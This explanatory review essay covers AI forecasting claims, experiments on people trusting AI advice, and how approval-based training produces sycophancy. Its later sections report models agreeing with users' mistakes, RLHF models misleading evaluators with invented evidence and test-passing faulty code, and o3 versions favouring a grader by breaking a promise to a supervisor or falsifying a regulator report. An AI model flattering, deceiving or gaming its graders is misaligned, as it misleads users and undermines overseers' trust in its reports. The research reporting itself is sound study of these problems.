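The first result is much harder to get by luck. At fair prices, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million without adding money, so luck is a poor explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried something similar. The firm, Preseen, also has a result that it did not report itself, second place for one of its bots in the spring Metaculus tournament.

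Even a real profit might not come from good forecasting. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) note in *Foresight Arena* that profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. A fast program could profit by buying from people who are slow to react to news, without being any better at predicting it.

They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8%, while losses on Polymarket, a rival exchange, averaged only 1.1%. The experiment tested general models, not the firms' specialized systems, so it doesn't contradict the founders' claims. But Zhang and colleagues reported all six results, while a reader of the founders' claims can't tell how many other attempts there were.

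To rule out selection, a firm would need a complete register of its accounts and strategies, including all deposits, confirmed by the exchange. It should then report its results from after it made the claim, because these, like the superforecasters' second-year results, can't have influenced the choice of whom to look at.

Foresight Arena, a public contest for AI forecasting agents, tries to make forecasting records hard to alter. Before the deadline, each agent publishes a code that is computed from its forecasts and a secret number but doesn't reveal the forecasts. When the agent later discloses the forecasts and the number, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the forecasts are unchanged.

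Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say the resulting record cannot be falsified or selectively reported. That seems right for a single account, but the swindler with the stock market letters could open 1,024 accounts and advertise only the most successful one. To prevent this, the contest would need to tie each account to an identified owner, or count all of an owner's accounts together.

### Rules that reward the wrong thing

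Averaging a Brier score over days, as the Good Judgment Project did, can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs if a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within 100 days, and he can only do so at a party meeting on day 50. A forecaster thinks the chance is 30%. If he resigns, her score is the average over the first 50 days. If he stays, she can safely forecast 0% for the other 50 days, which halves her average penalty for the earlier forecasts. She therefore gets the best expected score by saying 46% before the meeting.

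In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and Lawsen reported that the scoring rule at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. They also reported that Metaculus tournaments rewarded people for withholding information and for distorting their probabilities to finish in the top few places, the problem with prizes described earlier.

Metaculus's current bot tournaments avoid some of this. They mainly score the forecast that stands at one set time, so closing a question early does not change the weights. Bot makers compete for a share of the prize money (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026), which should make them less tempted to gamble on finishing first.

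They also rank bots by total rather than average points. This discourages bot makers from answering only a few questions and hoping for luck, but it penalizes good forecasters who answer selectively. In spring, one bot's average would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

Total scores can also make forecasters who answer many questions look more skilled than they are. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the site's own bots came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. That put it in the top 3%, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

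Specialized bots have since done better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he compares these placings to exhibition results and does not think they prove that AI equals the best human forecasters.

### Waiting for answers, or testing on old ones

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an agent whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the market price's, and roughly four times as many if the edge is 0.01. An edge of 0.02 is already large, because even an agent that always knew the true probability could achieve it only if market prices were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points. An AI can make the forecasts quickly, but the events still take months to happen.

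A developer who doesn't want to wait can ask about past events instead, but the answers may be in the AI's training data, or the AI may find them in an article published after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. Even a few leaks can distort the score. A model with a true Brier score of 0.122, like the best ones on ForecastBench in 2024, would match the superforecasters' 0.096 if about one answer in five had leaked, even though its forecasts on the other questions were no better.

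Careful testers try to block both routes. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024 that limited what the AI could know. The system was only as accurate as market prices, and its written reasoning showed that it relied on them. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters beat the market in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market's figure was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the extra confidence improved their Brier score for that forecast by less than 0.01.

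Questions whose answers are not yet known remain the safest test, but organizers who want results soon have to choose ones that resolve quickly. The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months. Clients often want forecasts of events much further in the future.

Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance that a new research program would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. One gave 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8, and cited 212 sources. The other gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three forecasts could be based on the same history of failed cold vaccines, and nobody can score them until 2040.

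Clients also want to know what would happen if they acted differently. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect, because a bad economy can both decide an election and continue after it. The institute's researchers are trying to measure this skill with a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

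Both people and AI have been poor at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI did solve one. A single 5% event proves little, but Alexander describes forecasters underestimating AI every year. Those misses may share one cause, but they are still a good reason not to assume that a forecaster's record on elections and interest rates carries over to a field changing this fast.

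## Experiments on people taking advice from AI

Most people who ask an AI for advice see an answer with some reasons for it, and have to decide whether to follow it without seeing how the AI scored in a forecasting tournament.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn which assistants to follow. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated how sure they were. The questions were hard enough that people did no better than chance. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

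The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always for the wrong answer, and a mixed one for the right answer half the time. In the fifth, every assistant disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to the assistant's answer.

| Experiment | Last question | Right answers shown after each conversation? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
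|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. With feedback, participants in the third experiment followed the helpful assistant about three times as often as the unhelpful one on the last question. Both assistants were wrong on that question, and participants had been 95% sure of the right answer, so the helpful assistant's good record made them easier to mislead.

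Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants followed an assistant that they had just seen fail four times, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Chance explains some of this, because the researchers estimate that people this unsure of an answer would change it about 40% of the time anyway. When there are only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since the client can do the opposite, but few participants seem to have used the assistant this way.

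Feedback had much the same effect in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiments with human advisers, where people also kept partly following an adviser who had always been wrong.

Some earlier studies found that people could judge human advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe one by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which participants guessed the years of historical events. Anyone who roughly knows the period can tell that an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is ignorant of it. A wrong answer to a two-option puzzle gives no such clue, and a chatbot can defend it with a plausible explanation. The different results may therefore come from the type of question rather than the use of AI.

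### AI and human advisers compared

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people advised by the AI ended up with its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for people advised by another participant. This gap was present in the first conversation, when neither adviser had a record. Among people who initially disagreed with their adviser, 83% of those advised by the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a person.

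Participants trusted the AI so much at the start that feedback could do little except lower their trust. By the last conversation, 90% of participants followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, too close to tell apart.

Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, so this result doesn't show that people defer to anything called AI. Those with a human adviser guessed "AI" about half the time, and their guess made no clear difference to whether they switched. A more likely explanation is the messages. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used math in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people.

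The human advisers were also amateurs defending whatever answer the researchers had given them. Even when that answer was right, they said something false in 35% of conversations, for example that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A physics teacher would probably have been more convincing. So the experiment shows that people trusted an AI more than a random stranger, but not that they would trust it more than a professional.

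### Flattery and resistance

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, and checked a sample of its labels against human ones. When an assistant's first message flattered the participant, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, equivalent to raising a 50% chance of persuading someone to about 71%. Misleading statements were also associated with success, although the labels for these were less reliable. Appeals to authority were associated with failure, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for other tactics and how much the participant argued back.

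These findings about flattery are correlations, since nobody assigned flattery at random. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and the older GPT-4.5 did so in 40%, but GPT-5 still persuaded most of the people it talked to. Flattery may help, but an AI can evidently persuade people without much of it.

People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were not. Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when their own answer was right. According to the researchers' statistical model, an assistant would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% sure, and 60% of those who were right and 90% sure. However, people who are sure of the right answer need advice least, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were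 wrong.

Some wrong answers were hard for the AI to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and GPT-4.5 had to argue that it reaches half its day-10 size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of those conversations. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, but the researchers had dropped this puzzle before they tested GPT-5.

### When wrong answers cost money

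The results may not carry over to everyday use. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to argue for wrong answers, and its mistakes might be easier or harder to notice than deliberate falsehoods. The first three experiments used students at one university, and all four used short conversations about puzzles in which participants had no personal stake. People might defend their views on politics or their own health more stubbornly. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, so they had little reason to be careful.

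Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The advice was nearly always wrong, because the researchers chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost never got right. (Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.)

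In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. They saw a reminder of this before every question.

| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |

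With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but most still answered questions they should have skipped. On these figures, people with access to the AI lost about six cents per question on average. In another experiment, access to the AI raised participants' confidence ratings from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake. The stake was only ten cents, and the choice of questions and model all but guaranteed bad advice, so the experiments can't show how often AI misleads people in practice. But they make it unlikely that a lack of payment fully explains the trust that Jones and colleagues observed.

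### Length, certainty and citations

People can judge an AI's answer by how it is written even if they never reply to it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants saw only the question, the answer and any explanation.

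Participants were poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' accuracy that the models' explanations did not convey.

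In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Some were about 100 words long, some about 30, and some only stated how sure the model was. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

People also trusted answers that opened with "I am sure" more than those that opened with "I am somewhat sure", and trusted those that opened with "I am not sure" least. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at judging which answers were right. But their own answers did not improve, because most didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

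Newer work is also consistent with the confidence heuristic. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, though the difference was at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that whether people accept an AI's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on its stated confidence.

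The same review describes an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. This would be expected if the AI hedged right answers as often as wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and people accept 90% of its plain answers and 50% of its hedged ones. If it hedges everything, people reject 28 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones than if it hedged nothing. If it hedges only 30 answers, 20 of which are wrong, they reject 4 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones.

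Citations can help a reader who opens them. Research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) suggests that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust in answers they only weakly support. Few readers may get the benefit, since participants in the experiment with random links seldom inspected one. Checking takes effort, and *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that even people whose task was to evaluate answers relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser, and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible.

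### Source labels

A label that says who wrote a text can also change how people judge it. For *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues had 505 people rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, using a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. People had written all 32 comments with AI help, but different groups of participants saw different labels.

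| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Labels that put a human first made people more lenient toward bad arguments by nearly a full point. People were no stricter with the AI label than with no label. Ratings of sound comments hardly changed with the label. Participants who saw the human-first labels also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they read less carefully.

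Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models differed in strictness, but the labels barely affected their ratings. So an AI could be a useful second reader when a person might be swayed by the author's identity, at least for spotting fallacies in short comments.

### AI as seller and as buyer

People are more wary of an AI that can profit at their expense. In Erlei's main market experiments, a buyer had either a small or a big problem and could pay a seller to diagnose and treat it. Without any rules, the seller could provide the cheap treatment, charge for the expensive one and leave a big problem unsolved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this when instructed to maximize the seller's income.

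Between 44% and 50% of buyers approached these AI sellers, compared with 66% for human sellers. It made sense to be more cautious with the AI sellers, because only 15% to 20% of human sellers chose to overcharge. When the rules required sellers to solve the problem, about 78% of buyers approached either kind.

This seems to contradict the high initial trust that Jones and colleagues found, but the situations were very different. Erlei's buyers knew how a seller could cheat them, and they saw prices rather than explanations. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments had no obvious motive to mislead, and it could argue for its answers.

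In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. When buyers could not see the goals and no rules protected them, 53% chose a seller whose AI pursued the seller's own income, probably because its prices were lower, and 20% chose one whose AI maximized the combined income of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goals, 11% chose the first kind of seller and 58% chose the second.

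Disclosure worked much better in this experiment than it did for human advisers with conflicts of interest, probably because the stated goal determined what the AI would do. A company's description of its own model's goals would not be reliable evidence unless someone could verify it. Companies may also prefer not to disclose, since sellers earned the most when their AI was selfish and buyers couldn't tell.

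*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated similar markets for 16 rounds, with GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. Sellers with selfish instructions almost always gave the cheap treatment to buyers with big problems. Most buyers stayed away at first, but nearly all were buying by the fourth round because prices had fallen. The buyers judged sellers by price and ignored their incentive to cheat.

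The buyers saw their earnings after every round, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain this. Letting them recognize individual sellers had inconsistent effects, though it should have helped them avoid the cheats. With selfish sellers, it cut the buyers' combined earnings from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they would have made by never buying. With sellers that had no stated goal, it raised them from $103 to $184. In an earlier experiment with people, recognizing sellers reduced overcharging from 79% to 62%. Erlei and Meub ran only 15 simulated markets per condition, all with one model, so other AI buyers may do better.

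## What AI learns when trained or ranked on approval

The AI answers that won people over in those experiments were often long and confident, and sometimes flattering. Developers seldom intend to build a model that flatters, but they commonly train on approval, which means adjusting a model to produce answers that human or AI raters prefer.

Three claims about what AI learns from approval are easy to confuse. Many tests support the first, that models display credibility cues, such as agreement with the user, when the facts don't justify them. The evidence is mixed on the second, that training on approval makes this more common. The third and boldest, that some models pursue approval as a goal, rests mostly on one set of experiments published in 2026.

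### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second AI model that gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores has to match how often raters prefer one answer to the other. In the standard formula, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters pick one kind of answer 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.
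3. Developers adjust the AI so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in an ideal case, the last step multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. β measures how hard the developers push for a high score.

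Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and before training the AI agrees with it 20% of the time. For simplicity, assume that all answers agreeing with the user get the same score, and all answers correcting the user get another. The table shows how often the AI agrees after training.

| Strength of training (β) | Raters pick agreement 60% of the time | Raters pick correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
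| 0 (none) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training on approval can turn raters' mild preference for length, technical vocabulary or footnotes into a nearly fixed habit in the AI. It favors true answers only as far as raters recognize and reward them, but when they do, it removes errors just as efficiently.

Shapira and colleagues note that training can't amplify agreement with a mistake if the original model never agrees with it, so firm knowledge protects a model. They also note that a strong preference in a few comparisons can outweigh a weak one in many. If raters favor agreement 56% to 44% in nine comparisons out of ten but reject it 95% of the time in the tenth, the average score favors correction.

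### How often models agree with mistakes

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, was already widespread in 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user said they liked it. When users questioned correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure.

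In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models a set of 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement, and another AI graded the replies. They counted agreement only when the case called for correction or caution, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so modern training does not inevitably produce severe sycophancy.

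The rate also depended on the user, averaging 34% when the message suggested that the user was closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a paragraph describing the user before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. The models weren't trained further between these tests, so a developer can make a model more sycophantic just by giving it a memory of its users. Because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to elicit flattery, the figures don't show how often models flatter people in ordinary use.

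### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a data set that Anthropic published for training assistants. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

The newer analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that raters prefer agreement only weakly overall. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two AI answers, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28% of comparisons and less agreeable in 20%. The gap was similar in the Anthropic data and close to zero in Community Alignment, a data set with raters from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

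But the exceptions matter because training can amplify them. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23 points on Chatbot Arena, 3 points in the Anthropic data, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. One possible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the question. The data sets also differ in other ways, including the instructions raters received, so the comparison is only suggestive.

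### Whether training makes it worse

Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a simple correction for 95% of the misconceptions they tested. The comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. The reward model may partly have been rewarding explanation rather than agreement. Corrections that gave reasons usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, although on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

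Optimizing for approval had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it gave more biased feedback and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the repeated mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

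Shapira and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such results. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and, for each question, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of attempts increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Whether training increases or reduces sycophancy therefore depends on which questions a developer trains on and how raters judged the answers.

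In principle, a developer could fix the problem by subtracting points when a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a deduction of 0.41 would hold the rate at 20%. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the falsehood. Shapira and colleagues derived this correction but did not test it.

**Wrong answers that are harder to catch.** *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training an AI on human feedback affects people's ability to check its work. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes for a computer program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

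| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training on approval barely improved the AI's accuracy. Its invented evidence became more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

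These numbers need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the AI was usually given only the beginning of each story. In about 87% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could not penalize a made-up quotation.

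Chandna and colleagues repaired one of Wen and colleagues' two story experiments and used a newer model. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, instead of falling as scores rose. When they reintroduced the missing-text problem, accuracy stayed near chance but still did not fall as scores rose, so the newer model or other changes explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how much this happens in practice.

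The story experiments are therefore best read as showing what happens when neither the AI nor its grader can find out the answer, so the grader can reward only persuasiveness. A competent developer working with short stories would avoid this problem, but it is harder to avoid with medical or financial advice, where raters may be no better than clients at judging the answer.

**The GPT-4o update.** In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, and began withdrawing the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

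OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the standard test results were good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and user approval was a poor substitute because people can like sycophantic answers.

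The episode is good evidence that sycophancy can get worse in a real product. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### When the rater is an AI

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions can lead such a judge to reward sycophancy. They asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. For "social harmony", the model instructed the judge to favor answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second set of instructions for each value rewarded its opposite.

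The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each set. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the instructions that promoted a value, 36.9% under those that opposed it, and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The difference between promoting and opposing went the same way for all 20 values and grew steadily during training. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. Careless instructions can thus make a model more sycophantic, though the effect in this experiment was small.

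AI judges may respond to other credibility cues too. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) found that the internal activity of three small models differed between reviews that readers trusted and reviews that they didn't. A model could use this difference when judging an answer, but the study did not test whether any model does. More reassuringly, source labels barely affected the AI models' ratings in the experiment described earlier.

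Invented references are a problem for any judge that can't look them up, such as the reward model that didn't have the story. Giving the judge the source would help only if the judge checked quotations against it.

### Rankings as a market for reputation

Developers also compete publicly for approval. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes, and Wen and colleagues note that companies use its ratings to train and advertise their products. The voters are often anonymous and may spend only a minute on a comparison.

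*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. This allows the same kind of selection as fund incubation.

Choosing the highest-rated of many versions of a model can raise its rank through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance gives each one's rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points too high. On the usual rating scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes against a rival, which could be enough to move up several places where models are closely matched.

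Some of the advantage may be real, since versions differ in quality and trying several on the public is a sensible way to choose one. The site could separate luck from quality by ranking the chosen version only on votes cast after it was chosen. It could also publish every version's score.

If a version wins because voters like its style, new votes would not correct for that. The site's data shows developers what voters like, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. Even limited extra data could improve a model's relative performance by up to 112% on a test drawn from the same kind of questions. Part of that could be real improvement at answering such questions, but the study attributes the gains to overfitting, meaning the models had adapted to the site rather than become better in general.

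Analysts can adjust a ranking for length and formatting by estimating how much each contributes to winning. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes with answers that are 200 words longer than its rivals'. If every extra 100 words generally adds 0.15 to the log-odds of winning, length accounts for 0.30 of the model's 0.41 advantage. With answers of equal length, the model would win about 53% of the time.

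This adjustment can be unfair to a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete. It also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Counting words is easy, but measuring unjustified confidence requires knowing which answers are wrong. On the similar site described earlier, votes rose almost as much with irrelevant citations as with supporting ones, so adjusting for the total number of citations would penalize both.

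### Whether models pursue the grader's approval

None of this shows that a model has approval as a goal. An AI could agree with users out of habit, without any internal representation of someone who rewards it for agreeing. Behavior in training can't show whether approval is the goal, because a model that aims for a high score and one that does what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

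In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a grader's preferences by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles. Stating the grader's preference in a question works less well, because models may recognize the question as a test.

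The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less across versions when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later versions were probably not just better at absorbing the documents. The trend toward the grader was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others.

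Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
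| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

So the late version could behave very honestly, but mostly when it predicted the grader would reward honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report to regulators. A good result on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model predicted honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on copies of another model, each of which they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though it often failed to detect the copy trained to please users. They also tested a version of that model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

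This is the best evidence that training can make a model pursue approval, but the approval came from an automated code grader, so it doesn't show that chatbots flatter people to earn a thumbs-up. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the public never used them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' efforts to score well as "still somewhat incoherent", which suggests that the models don't consistently pursue a single goal.

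A model can learn such a goal if deliberately trained to. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it does so, for AI auditors to practice on. This does not show how often ordinary training produces the same result.

Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its objectives. Both kinds of model could behave identically while someone is grading them. But a model that valued approval only as a means would have no reason to keep seeking it once the grader could no longer affect the model.

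## Training AI to report its own confidence

When a question has a known answer, developers can reward a model for each right answer instead of relying on raters' approval. They commonly do this when training models on math and programming. This method removes the incentive to flatter a rater, but it encourages guessing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that "I don't know" is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, because it earns zero points, like a wrong answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it can expect to score 64 and make 36 errors.

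Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer when wrong answers and "I don't know" both get zero points.

Such errors begin before any grading, as a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but they argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still score below an answer containing errors. Letting the model search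 the web doesn't change the incentive, since guessing still earns a better score when the search fails.

### A penalty for wrong answers

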